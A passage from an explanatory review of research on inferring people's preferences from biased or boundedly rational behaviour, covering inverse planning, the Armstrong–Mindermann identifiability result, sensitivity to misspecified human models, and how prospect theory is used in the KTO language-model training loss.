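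Beth's route has another explanation if the noodle shop is closed and she may not know it. She might have been walking to the noodle shop, found it closed, and settled for the café. The model therefore gave high probability both to Beth avoiding temptation and to her being misinformed.

In a third scenario, the same person chose doughnuts on two occasions and took Beth's detour to the café on another. The model gave a 59 percent probability that the person preferred the café. A version that left out changes of mind inferred that they preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

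The researchers then asked people to interpret the same routes. In the first experiment, 120 subjects learned that the person knew the area well and saw two earlier trips that suggested the person liked the café. When the subjects rated possible explanations, they rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's.

In the second experiment, subjects had no such background and wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. Some suggested that Alice didn't know about the closer branch, or preferred the doughnuts at the other one. The three explanations the model supported best were the three subjects gave most often. This is modest evidence for the model, since the comparison covered only four types of explanation.

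In the third experiment, 50 subjects saw the trips with two doughnut meals and one café meal, and 54 percent said the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 59 percent, but that figure is the model's degree of confidence, not a share of answers. They report a margin of error of 7 points either way, so the subjects' result is also consistent with an even split. Still, it shows that many people don't simply count choices, since a count would favour doughnuts two to one.

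All three experiments test whether the model's inferences about other people match those of ordinary observers. They can't show whether it correctly infers what real people want, because Alice and Beth are invented. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this by calling for a better standard than human guesses. The researcher must also specify the possible biases, the shape of the discount curve and the range of each setting, and a wrong choice can do harm. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) found that assuming rationality in a person with two decision systems can lead to inferring the wrong goals and to unhelpful interventions.

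### Drivers who don't notice the ice

People also make mistakes because they can't attend to everything. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who picks a few objects to think about and plans as if nothing else existed. The value of attending to a set of objects is the reward the resulting plan would actually earn, minus one point per object in the set. A driver overtaking on a motorway should therefore notice the car in the next lane and ignore one parked at the roadside.

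The model gives each type of object a bias weight. A driver from a warm place might have a negative weight for ice, which makes them less likely to notice it. The driver chooses a set of objects to keep in mind by softmax over value plus bias, and keeps to that set for the whole trip. Inverse planning then searches for the weights that make the observed driving most probable, summing over all the sets the driver might have chosen.

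In a simple grid world, reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a parked car loses 100 and hitting a traffic cone loses 10. Ice has no penalty of its own, but the car slips sideways on it 40 percent of the time. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases, each making 125 trips, and recovered the weights fairly well for ice and cones but less well for parked cars. Hitting a parked car loses so many points that most drivers will notice one whatever their bias, so the bias has little effect on what they do.

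They also tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain a driver who tends to overlook ice. They started from the true rewards and allowed a bonus for driving on ice, another for ice between cones, two kinds of random error and a different discount factor. Even the best fit was poor. The real driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the fitted driver mostly visited one of them, moved more erratically and sometimes missed the goal. A driver who enjoys ice but knows it is slippery will plan differently from one who hasn't noticed it.

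Banerjee and colleagues conclude that there may not always be a sensible reward function that captures human behaviour, but they tested only two bonuses in one scenario. Rawat and Rust point out that an analyst can always fit observed choices perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often people take it in that situation. Such a reward would match how often the driver makes each move at each point on this road. But it would only redescribe the driving, and it would predict poorly on a road with ice in other places.

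Finally, the researchers used a realistic simulator with ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. The 215 simulated drivers each noticed only one other vehicle, with biases based on where vehicles were and how they were moving. About 12 minutes of driving per driver was enough to recover these biases reliably. The surrounding traffic followed real human trajectories, but the researchers used the same model to simulate the drivers and to infer their attention. The method also assumes that the rewards are known and needs a list of possible biases. It has not yet been shown to find the biases of a real driver, whose attention will shift during a trip.

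### How far ahead people look

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which applies these ideas to language models' choices, uses separate parameters for caring less about the distant future and for ignoring it. An agent that discounts the future heavily will still react to a large enough reward ten steps away, but one that plans only five steps ahead won't.

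In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let the planning depth change from moment to moment. They used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road on foot and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Their method trains a classifier to tell human moves from simulated ones and uses it to learn a reward function. Several simulated planners share this reward but add it up over different numbers of steps, from 2 to 10 for pedestrians and from 12 to 24 (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) for drivers. Each planner uses a learned estimate for anything further away, so even the shallow planners take some account of the later future. A separate network weights the planners according to the current situation.

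The table shows how often each model's most likely move matched what people did on maps and traffic scenarios not used in training.

| Model | Pedestrians | Drivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward with unlimited planning (the standard method) | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Reward with one fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Reward with depth fixed for each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Reward with depth that varies by situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
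| Direct imitation, without a reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |
| Simple time-to-collision rule | 48.5% | 79.4% |

Varying the depth by situation gave the best results of any method that learned a reward. The model with a depth fixed for each episode had the same number of parameters, so extra flexibility alone is unlikely to explain the last 3 to 4 points of improvement. But direct imitation predicted people's moves better in both tasks, and a simple rule based on time to collision also predicted them better on the highway. When playing whole episodes by itself, the reward-based model matched people's success rate slightly better than imitation did.

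A reward function is useful if it separates what people want from how they plan, and there is some sign that the learned reward does this. The researchers divided the crossing task into ten types of situation. The learned reward favoured stepping forward over standing still in all ten, but people more often stood still in six of them. Plausibly, pedestrians want to get across but wait when a car is near. Nobody measured what the pedestrians wanted, so we can't check this.

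The evidence that the inferred depth reflects people's character is weaker. More anxious pedestrians varied their depth less (a correlation of −0.30), but this was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for their task scores. More impulsive drivers changed depth more when they were close to another car (a correlation of 0.42 after the same adjustment), but this measure was barely reproducible across training runs. Kim and colleagues describe the depth as a proxy for foresight and suggest testing it by putting people under time pressure.

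Unlike the attention model, the planning-depth method doesn't require the reward to be known in advance. It does assume that people want the same things at every planning depth, that the researcher has chosen a suitable set of depths, and that people discount later steps by a factor of 0.99.

### People who are still learning

Most of these models assume that people's wants and habits stay the same during observation. But someone new to a film service may try several genres before discovering they like thrillers, so their early choices are weak evidence of their tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person's choices without seeing how much the person enjoyed them. The work is mathematical and includes no experiments.

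They start with a weak assumption, that the viewer's average loss from not always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do well at identifying the best option by guessing whatever the viewer chose last. But the observer can't learn how much the viewer likes anything else. If someone only watches thrillers, the record fits equally well whether they hate comedies or like them just as much as thrillers.

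A softmax viewer reveals more, because they sometimes choose their second and third favourites. As with the annotators' votes, the observer can turn the shares of choices into differences in reward. At β = 1, picking thrillers twice as often as comedies means the reward for thrillers is higher by ln 2, or about 0.7. The viewer's early experiments distort these shares, but less so as more choices come in. If the viewer learns at a typical rate, the observer's average error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of choices, so halving it takes about four times as much data. The guarantee is weaker for options the viewer rarely picks.

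This result requires the observer to know β, and the viewer to try every option at least once and form estimates of their own enjoyment that converge on the truth. A viewer who gives up on documentaries after one dull example would never correct the mistake, and the observer would record it as a preference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that the softmax assumption doesn't really capture bounded rationality, since a perfect softmax chooser would have to know exactly how rewarding each option is.

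## Can data separate people's wants from their mistakes?

The planning models above infer a person's wants and limits together, but they consider only the limits that a researcher has listed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that without further assumptions, no amount of behavioural data can replace such a list and let a system work out which of people's actions were mistakes.

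### Opposite wants, identical behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and limits. An observer sees only the actions. They give the observer every advantage by assuming that it already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more observation would add nothing.

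Suppose someone buys only small bags of crisps and finishes every bag they open. Each planner in this table produces that behaviour when paired with the wants beside it.

| How the person plans | What the person wants | How to help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always does what they like best | Small bags, eaten to the end | Change nothing |
| Always does what they like least | Large bags, left unfinished | Do the reverse of what they do |
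| Acts the same way whatever they want | Nothing | Nothing makes a difference |
| Plans well but gives in to an open bag | Fewer crisps | Keep crisps out of the house |

All four rows fit the behaviour equally well, though most people would find the first or last plausible and the other two absurd. Any reward function fits any behaviour if we combine it with a planner that ignores rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the observer does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits the data would make the observer's regret at least half the worst possible.

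### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

Many theories often fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything a person would do is a million bits long (a made-up number).

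1. We can turn any planner and reward function that fit the person into such a program by adding a short instruction to apply one to the other. No explanation that fits can therefore be much shorter than a million bits.
2. To write the "acts the same way whatever they want" explanation, we take the million-bit program, tell it to ignore rewards, and set every reward to zero. This adds very little.
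3. To write the "does what they like best" explanation, we give a reward of 1 to whatever the million-bit program would do and 0 to everything else, then add a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Two minus signs turn this into the "does what they like least" explanation.

These three explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation can be, although none of them tells us anything about the person.

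A sensible explanation is probably longer because it has to specify how strong each bias is. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation would have to include both effect sizes, which depend on what people would have paid without the bias. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, citing evidence that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as irrational, and that even one person's judgement changes from one occasion to another.

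Armstrong and Mindermann don't need the conjecture to show that simplicity fails to separate a reward function from its opposite. If we reverse both the planner and every reward in the sensible explanation, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows only slightly. A strict preference for short programs halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so even ten extra bits would make the reversed version about 1,000 times less likely. But program length depends on the programming language, and the reversed version could be shorter in another language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the right explanation is the shortest in some languages, but we would have to know the right explanation already to choose one of them.

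Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann show that penalising running time does not rule out the same explanations. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function would favour the explanation that the person wants nothing, and limiting only the complexity of the planner would favour the explanation that the person always does what they like best.

People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these from behaviour alone. A machine learning system needs such assumptions too, and its designer has to supply them.

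### Learning the planner from tasks with known rewards

A few general assumptions may be enough to separate people's wants from their mistakes. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a system could learn a person's biases from data with the help of such assumptions. They worried that designers might choose the wrong bias. In their example, a graduate student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a system designed to assume impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night.

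The researchers simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. They used six kinds of planner, each with and without softmax noise: optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, and the naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters from the previous section. A neural network learned to predict a person's moves from a map and its rewards. The researchers could then work backwards from observed moves to rewards by adjusting the rewards until the network's predictions matched the moves.

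They tried two ways of avoiding the Armstrong–Mindermann problem. In one, they trained a network on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. In the other, they knew none of the rewards but assumed that people are close to optimal. They first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations. Both methods also assume that a person plans the same way on every map.

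The scores below show how much true reward an optimal planner would collect by following the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | Six types without noise | Six types with noise | All twelve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assume people are optimal | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Assume people follow softmax | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from optimal | 87 | 86 | 86 |
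| Learn planner and rewards together, with no starting point | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Assume people are near-optimal, with exact planning instead of a network | 96 | 48 | 72 |

The method with no starting point recovered almost none of the reward, but it best predicted people's moves when the researchers changed the walls. It predicted 72 percent of an optimal person's moves, compared with 62 percent for the method that used known rewards. A planner and a reward function can fit each other well enough to predict behaviour even when the reward function is useless by itself, so a developer who checked only the predictions would have picked the method that was worst at recovering the reward.

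Both of the other learning methods beat the usual assumptions on average, but they gained nothing on people who acted without noise, even though five of those six types were biased. Assuming that these people were optimal worked just as well, and better still with exact planning. Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning people's biases was much smaller than the loss from using a neural network, which plans only approximately. The task may also have been too easy, because a system can score well by finding the best square, and a biased person who eventually reaches that square reveals it.

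The study used no human data, and people might not meet its assumptions. Shah and colleagues point out that people probably have different biases in different tasks because they use shortcuts suited to each one. Someone also has to know what people want in the training tasks, which is easy in a game with a score but harder when people are choosing what to watch.

### What choices can determine

Economists usually tackle a narrower problem. They assume a particular planner, typically one that plans ahead correctly and chooses by softmax, and ask whether choices then determine the rewards. Rawat and Rust explain that choices alone are still not enough, because they show only how much better one action is than another, counting everything the person expects to follow.

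Suppose a person faces ten situations with two possible actions in each. The data contain only ten independent numbers, namely how often the person takes the first action in each situation. The unknowns are 20 rewards, a discount factor, and 200 probabilities for where the person thinks each action will lead.

Since most of these unknowns are beliefs, asking people what they believe could help a great deal. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which Alice plays poker against Bob and calls with a strong hand. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because he is betting confidently. These opposite wants lead to the same action, but we could tell them apart if we could find out whether she expected to win.

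We would still have to assume that Alice acts sensibly on her beliefs. A player who expected to win but wanted to lose would also call if she always did what she liked least. Armstrong and Mindermann consider looking inside Alice's reasoning instead, to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This works if Alice is a program with clearly labelled variables, but with a human brain we would first have to establish what its parts represent.

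Knowing the person's beliefs and discount factor isn't enough either, because there are 20 rewards and only ten facts about choices. Suppose someone cycles to a lake every Sunday. They might dislike the ride (−2) and love the lake (5), or love the ride (3) and feel nothing about the lake (0). The trip is worth 3 in both cases, so both explanations predict the same choices. If the lake closed, however, they would stay at home in the first case and still go for a ride in the second.

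One solution is to assume that we know the reward for one action in every situation, which Rawat and Rust call an anchor. This supplies the ten missing facts in our example. They describe a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction in which the researchers assumed that leaving the story had a reward of zero. Rawat and Rust warn that the assumption is "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor still fits the observed choices perfectly. The error shows up only later, when the rewards or the predictions for new conditions turn out to be wrong.

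Another solution is to watch the same person in different conditions. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that two environments are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant, if actions have different enough consequences in each. We could also watch the cyclist on Sundays when the lake is closed, for example. But the proof relies on the economists' assumption about how people plan. A cyclist with the opposite tastes who always did what they liked least would behave the same way as ours, whether the lake was open or closed.

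### Correcting for impatience

Choices can also fail to show what an impatient person should do, even when we know exactly how impatient they are. Suppose a cyclist uses hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, so they count a reward one step away at half its value. Two explanations of the cyclist's behaviour can still predict the same choice.

| | Ride | Lake | Value to the cyclist at home | Value without discounting |
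| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dislikes the ride, loves the lake | −2 | 6 | −2 + 6/2 = 1 | 4 |
| Loves the ride, dislikes the lake | 3 | −4 | 3 − 4/2 = 1 | −1 |

An adviser correcting for the cyclist's impatience would recommend the trip in the first case and advise against it in the second. The adviser could never tell from the cyclist's choices at home which advice was right.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in almost any environment where people's actions affect where they end up. For every reward function, there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different best course of action for someone who discounts the next step differently. This is true of naive planners, sophisticated planners and resolute planners, who stick to their original plan, even if the observer has unlimited data and knows the person's β, discount function and type of planner.

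The two explanations in our example would lead to the same advice if the adviser discounted the future as the cyclist does, because the trip is worth 1 either way. The ambiguity does harm only when the adviser tries to remove the impatience, which is usually the reason for modelling it. It also affects people who discount exponentially, if the adviser uses a different rate. The proofs cover behaviour in a single environment, on tasks that end within a fixed number of steps. Extra evidence could still distinguish the two explanations, since the second cyclist would go out when the lake was closed and the first would not.

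### What does a wrong error model cost?

Designers have to make assumptions about people's errors. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied how much harm a wrong assumption does. They used simulated people because researchers can't assign biases to real people and don't know their true rewards.

One study starts with the standard calculation for perfect planning, which values each situation by the best available combination of immediate reward and future value. It then changes parts of this calculation to model eight kinds of error. For example, a short-sighted person stops calculating after a few steps, and an optimist exaggerates the chance of good outcomes.

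In 20 small random environments, an observer watched up to 30 moves and tried to work out which of 64 reward functions the person had. The observer knew exactly what kind of error the person made. With 30 moves, seven of the eight kinds of error, each at its best setting, revealed more about the person's rewards than perfect rationality did. Many other settings made the rewards harder to infer.

A simulated driving task shows how errors can reveal a driver's preferences. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars regardless of how much they cared about speed. A driver who planned three or five steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed, but otherwise drove off the road to overtake. The observer had to choose among four possible sets of preferences, so a random guess would have a 25 percent chance of being right.

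| Steps the driver plans ahead | Typical probability given to the true preferences | Similarity of inferred and true rewards (maximum 1), second method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 |

The seven-step driver revealed almost nothing about what they wanted because they acted the same way whatever their goals were. By contrast, annotators' random errors are informative because they show how strongly people prefer one option to another. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate tasks to robots, but haven't tried it.

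These benefits depend on having the right model of the error. When the observer wrongly assumed softmax noise with β = 10, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, if a short-sighted person takes a small nearby reward because they haven't noticed a larger one further away, an observer that assumes softmax will conclude that the two rewards are worth about the same.

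An imperfect model of the person's errors could still help the observer. In many cases, the observer did much better than with the softmax assumption when it was given the kind of error but not its strength. It also did better than with softmax when its model had the wrong form of short-sightedness, treating someone who ignores everything beyond a certain step as someone who discounts the future steeply.

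Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether small errors in a model of human behaviour could lead to large errors in the rewards inferred with it. They measured the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is zero when the two give every action the same probability.

In theory, a person can behave almost exactly as the model assumes and still have rewards very different from the ones an observer infers. Hong and colleagues construct such a person for any data set in which people choose from a continuous range of actions. In their example, the person is a billion times more likely than the model assumes to take the one action in the data, but only if their reward parameter is below 0.001. This quirk affects such a narrow range of actions that it barely changes the divergence between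 the model and the person's actual behaviour. It is also extremely contrived, because it has to match the exact actions the observer recorded.

Hong and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the probability of an action changes smoothly with the rewards. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never lead them to choose vanilla. They then prove that

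expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average divergence,

where c is larger when the data favour the best-fitting rewards more sharply. A better model of people therefore guarantees a tighter limit on the error. Because the limit applies to the squared error, we would have to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve the limit on the error itself.

This guarantee can be very weak in practice. Hong and colleagues give a formula for the largest divergence that could result from assuming the wrong discount factor. If there are five actions, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the model assumes a discount factor of 0.99 when the true one is 0.9, the formula gives a limit of 900, which is far too high to be useful. The smoothness assumption also fails in some simple navigation problems.

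Their simulations are more reassuring, because in every case small divergences led to small errors in the inferred rewards. The simulated people either chose between a distant goal and a nearer stopping point in one of three grid worlds, or played a game about landing a spacecraft. They underestimated the chance of slipping, were short-sighted, misjudged the engine's power or were still learning the game.

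This doesn't contradict Chan and colleagues, because treating a short-sighted person as noisily rational can be a large error. But Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would determine the rewards if the model were correct, so their guarantee doesn't address the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

### Fitting β when people are biased

Designers who can't identify a person's biases might still use softmax and adjust β to suit the person. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways to model people's choices. The default version sets β to 1. The fitted version estimates β by giving people a known goal and seeing how well they pursue it. The oracle version uses the true β or, for biased people, the true bias. In the simulations, the researchers fitted β using four known reward functions and five responses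 to each, then inferred an unknown reward function from five further responses.

When the simulated people followed softmax, the fitted version performed about as well as the oracle, and it beat the default by a wide margin when people were very noisy. Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. If someone picks the worse of two options whose rewards differ by 1, a model with β = 1 gives that choice a probability of 27 percent, so it is weak evidence against the true rewards. With β = 10, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, so a single slip would almost rule out the true rewards.

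Fitting β helped less with systematic biases. It improved on the default for people who were short-sighted or who judged an experience by its most intense moment, but not for optimists or pessimists. The fitted version often did much worse than the oracle. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best β for a short-sighted person was similar whatever their rewards were, so an estimate from one task carried over to another. The best β for an optimist varied much more.

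A good fit didn't guarantee the right rewards either. When people were extremely short-sighted, softmax could match their behaviour closely, and about equally well, with many different reward functions. Better estimates of β can't solve this problem, but a better model of the bias can help. The oracle, which was given their degree of short-sightedness, inferred their rewards more accurately from the same kind of behaviour.

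The value of β also affects which questions a system should ask. Demonstrations revealed the most about careful people, but comparisons revealed more about very noisy people, who have fewer ways to go wrong when choosing between two options. In one test, simulated people were poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1) and good at comparisons (β = 10). A system that assumed β = 1 for both chose worse questions and learned less, so setting β too low is not always safe.

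### Tests with people

There is much less evidence from humans. Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a model to imitate them. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then tried to infer the landing pad's position from this behaviour, using models of the player that ranged from near-optimal to the trained imitation. The closer the model was to the real players, the more accurate the inferred position was.

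This is a favourable test, because it involved only one unknown number and the researchers improved the model by mixing in more and more of the correct answer. A developer doesn't have the correct answer and might improve a model in some respects while making it worse in others.

Ghosal and colleagues tested seven people in a grid world. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers made the demonstrations difficult by having the controls slip. They estimated β from four of the reward functions and used it to infer the fifth. Fitting β improved inferences from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the system could choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison.

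In both studies, the researchers told people what to aim for, which let them check the inferred rewards against the true ones. Ghosal and colleagues also needed a known goal to estimate β, and they acknowledge that giving people one may be difficult in other settings. It is also unclear whether people make the same errors when pursuing an assigned goal in a game as they do when pursuing what they want in everyday life.

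## What does prospect theory do inside language model training?

The methods in the last two sections model people's errors to correct for them. Some researchers instead build a known distortion of human judgement into a language model's training objective, then train the model to maximise the distorted value. They take the distortion from prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 and extended in 1992 to explain how people choose between gambles.

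### How people value a gamble

Prospect theory uses a value function to represent how good or bad each outcome feels and a weighting function to represent how much each probability counts in the decision.

The value function measures an outcome z from a reference point z₀, such as the money a person already has:

v(z) = (z − z₀)^α for gains, and −λ(z₀ − z)^α for losses.

If α is below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. If λ is above 1, losses matter more than equal gains, which is called loss aversion. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiments, the median estimates were α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25.

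Suppose a gamble offers an 80 percent chance of winning $100 and a 20 percent chance of losing $100. Its expected value is $60. With a reference point of zero, the win feels like 100^0.88, or 57.5, and the loss feels like −2.25 × 57.5, or −129.5. The gamble as a whole is worth

0.8 × 57.5 − 0.2 × 129.5 ≈ 20.1.

A certain gain of about $30 has the same value, so the median person would swap the gamble for half its expected value.

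That calculation takes the probabilities at face value. The weighting function replaces a probability p with

Ω(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

At γ = 1 the probabilities are unchanged, but most people have a γ below 1, which inflates small probabilities and shrinks large ones. At γ = 0.65, for example, 20 percent counts as 26 percent and 80 percent as 64 percent, so the gamble is worth only about $4.

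When a gamble has several possible gains, the weighting function applies to the chance of winning at least a given amount. For example, a gamble might offer a 60 percent chance of $50 and a 20 percent chance of $100. The function turns the 80 percent chance of winning at least $50 into 64 percent, and the 20 percent chance of winning $100 into 26 percent. The $50 prize gets the difference, a weight of 38 percent. The extreme outcome therefore gets more weight than its probability, and the moderate one gets less.

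These patterns are well established for money. According to the research blog Data Colada, people will pay more than $1 for a 1 percent chance of winning $100, and more than $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $100. The blog reports that dozens or possibly hundreds of studies have replicated results like these. Why people behave this way is less settled. A paper in the *American Economic Review* argues that the cause is the difficulty of valuing gambles, and that how people think about probabilities or outcomes has little to do with it.

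### Learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) used prospect theory's value function to design a training method called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO). Its main rival was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without fitting a separate reward model. KTO needs only single answers that someone has marked as good or bad, as with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that chat services collect.

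1. Take a prompt, an answer and its label. The answer doesn't need a partner to compare it with.
2. Calculate the outcome, r = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for a frozen copy from before training. If training has doubled the answer's probability, r is ln 2, or about 0.7.
3. Estimate the reference point z₀, which is the average of r over the answers the model would now give. Generating new answers is slow, so the program matches each prompt with an answer to a different prompt in the same batch and averages r over these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, it uses zero.
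4. Calculate the value. For a good answer this is λ_good × σ(s(r − z₀)), and for a bad one it is λ_bad × σ(s(z₀ − r)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The constant s sets how quickly the curve flattens.
5. Adjust the model to raise the average value.

Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the original value function with the logistic curve σ because the exponent made training numerically unstable. Both curves flatten for large gains and large losses. The table shows the effect on a good answer at the default settings, s = 0.1 and λ_good = 1.

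| r − z₀ | Value | Push on the model, compared with the maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −50 | 0.01 | 3% |
| −20 | 0.12 | 42% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 20 | 0.88 | 42% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 3% |

Training therefore concentrates on answers near the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this helps because a "good" answer may be mislabelled if the model assigns it a very low probability. But training may also neglect correct answers that are hard to learn.

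KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, in comparisons judged mostly by GPT-4. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90 percent of the good answers. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, one model scored 53.5 percent after KTO and 40.0 percent after DPO.

Ethayarajh and colleagues explain such results with a wider category, human-aware losses. A loss belongs to it if it applies a value function to the difference between an answer's r and a reference point. DPO qualifies, as does the clipped loss in PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The category is loose, because the value function must never decrease but needn't flatten or weight losses more heavily than gains. Two methods that qualify did better than two that don't, but the difference was statistically significant only for models with at least 13 billion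 parameters. The four methods also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that resemblance to human judgement caused the difference.

### The missing loss aversion

KTO's default settings contain no loss aversion. The weights for desirable and undesirable outputs are both 1, and the logistic curve is symmetric about the reference point. An outcome 20 above that point raises the value by 0.38, and an outcome 20 below lowers it by the same amount. In prospect theory's value function for money, the loss would count 2.25 times as much as the gain.

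If anything, the recommended settings give more weight to good answers than to bad ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise choosing weights so that the good answers together count for 1 to 1.5 times as much as the bad ones in total. If the data contain ten bad answers for every good one, that means setting λ_bad to 1 and λ_good between 10 and 15.

They also tested different weights while training a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives its scores on four benchmarks, with λ_bad fixed at 1.

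| λ_good | General knowledge (MMLU) | Maths (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) | Mixed reasoning (BBH) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 57.4 | 47.0 | 32.2 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 58.3 | 52.0 | 30.3 | 50.6 |
| 1 | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 45.4 |
| 2 | 58.1 | 43.0 | 32.1 | 45.3 |

To match the median person's loss aversion, λ_good, the weight on good answers, would need to be about 0.44. The closest setting, 0.5, did slightly better than equal weights at programming but much worse at maths and mixed reasoning. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones, and that heavier weights on bad answers might suit a task like preventing toxic language.

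Even unequal weights would not reproduce loss aversion exactly. Prospect theory applies λ to any outcome below the reference point, but KTO chooses between λ_good and λ_bad by the answer's label. A good answer below the reference point therefore still gets λ_good. The two schemes match only once training has moved every good answer above the reference point and every bad one below it.

One of the paper's explanations for KTO's success also relies on a proof that assumes λ_good and λ_bad are equal. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer answer A and 40 percent prefer B. If the original model favours B strongly enough, the best model by DPO's standard will still produce B more often. Under the equal-we
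ights assumption, KTO raises A's probability relative to B's.

Later papers often overlook this. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) gives a reason why KTO's "loss-averse weighting" is appropriate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says a thumbs-down should have a stronger effect than a thumbs-up, but lists both default weights as 1.0. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) attributes the loss aversion to asymmetric flattening of the logistic curve, but the curve is symmetric. The rule that z₀ can't be negative does create some asymmetry, but it works against loss aversion. As training makes a bad answer less likely, the answer moves away from the steepest part of the curve, so its gradient shrinks.

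In practice, the weights mostly correct for unequal numbers of examples. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) adapts the loss to control tasks in which each stretch of behaviour is labelled "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers describe their two weights as reflecting loss aversion, but they set the ratio using the number of examples of each kind and a tuning constant.

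### KTO as a classifier

KTO can also be explained without psychology. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) treat r, multiplied by a constant, as the score of a classifier that sorts answers into good and bad. They prove that the classifier's usual loss, cross-entropy, is always higher than the DPO loss on the same answers. Reducing the classifier's loss therefore lowers the maximum possible DPO loss, even though nobody has compared two answers.

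In experiments by Jung and colleagues, this plain classifier did worse than DPO. It improved a great deal when they subtracted from every score the midpoint between the average scores of the good and bad answers. This midpoint serves as a reference point, but they derived it by minimising the gap between the two losses. KTO achieved only about half of DPO's improvement on one of their two datasets, a collection of conversations from Anthropic.

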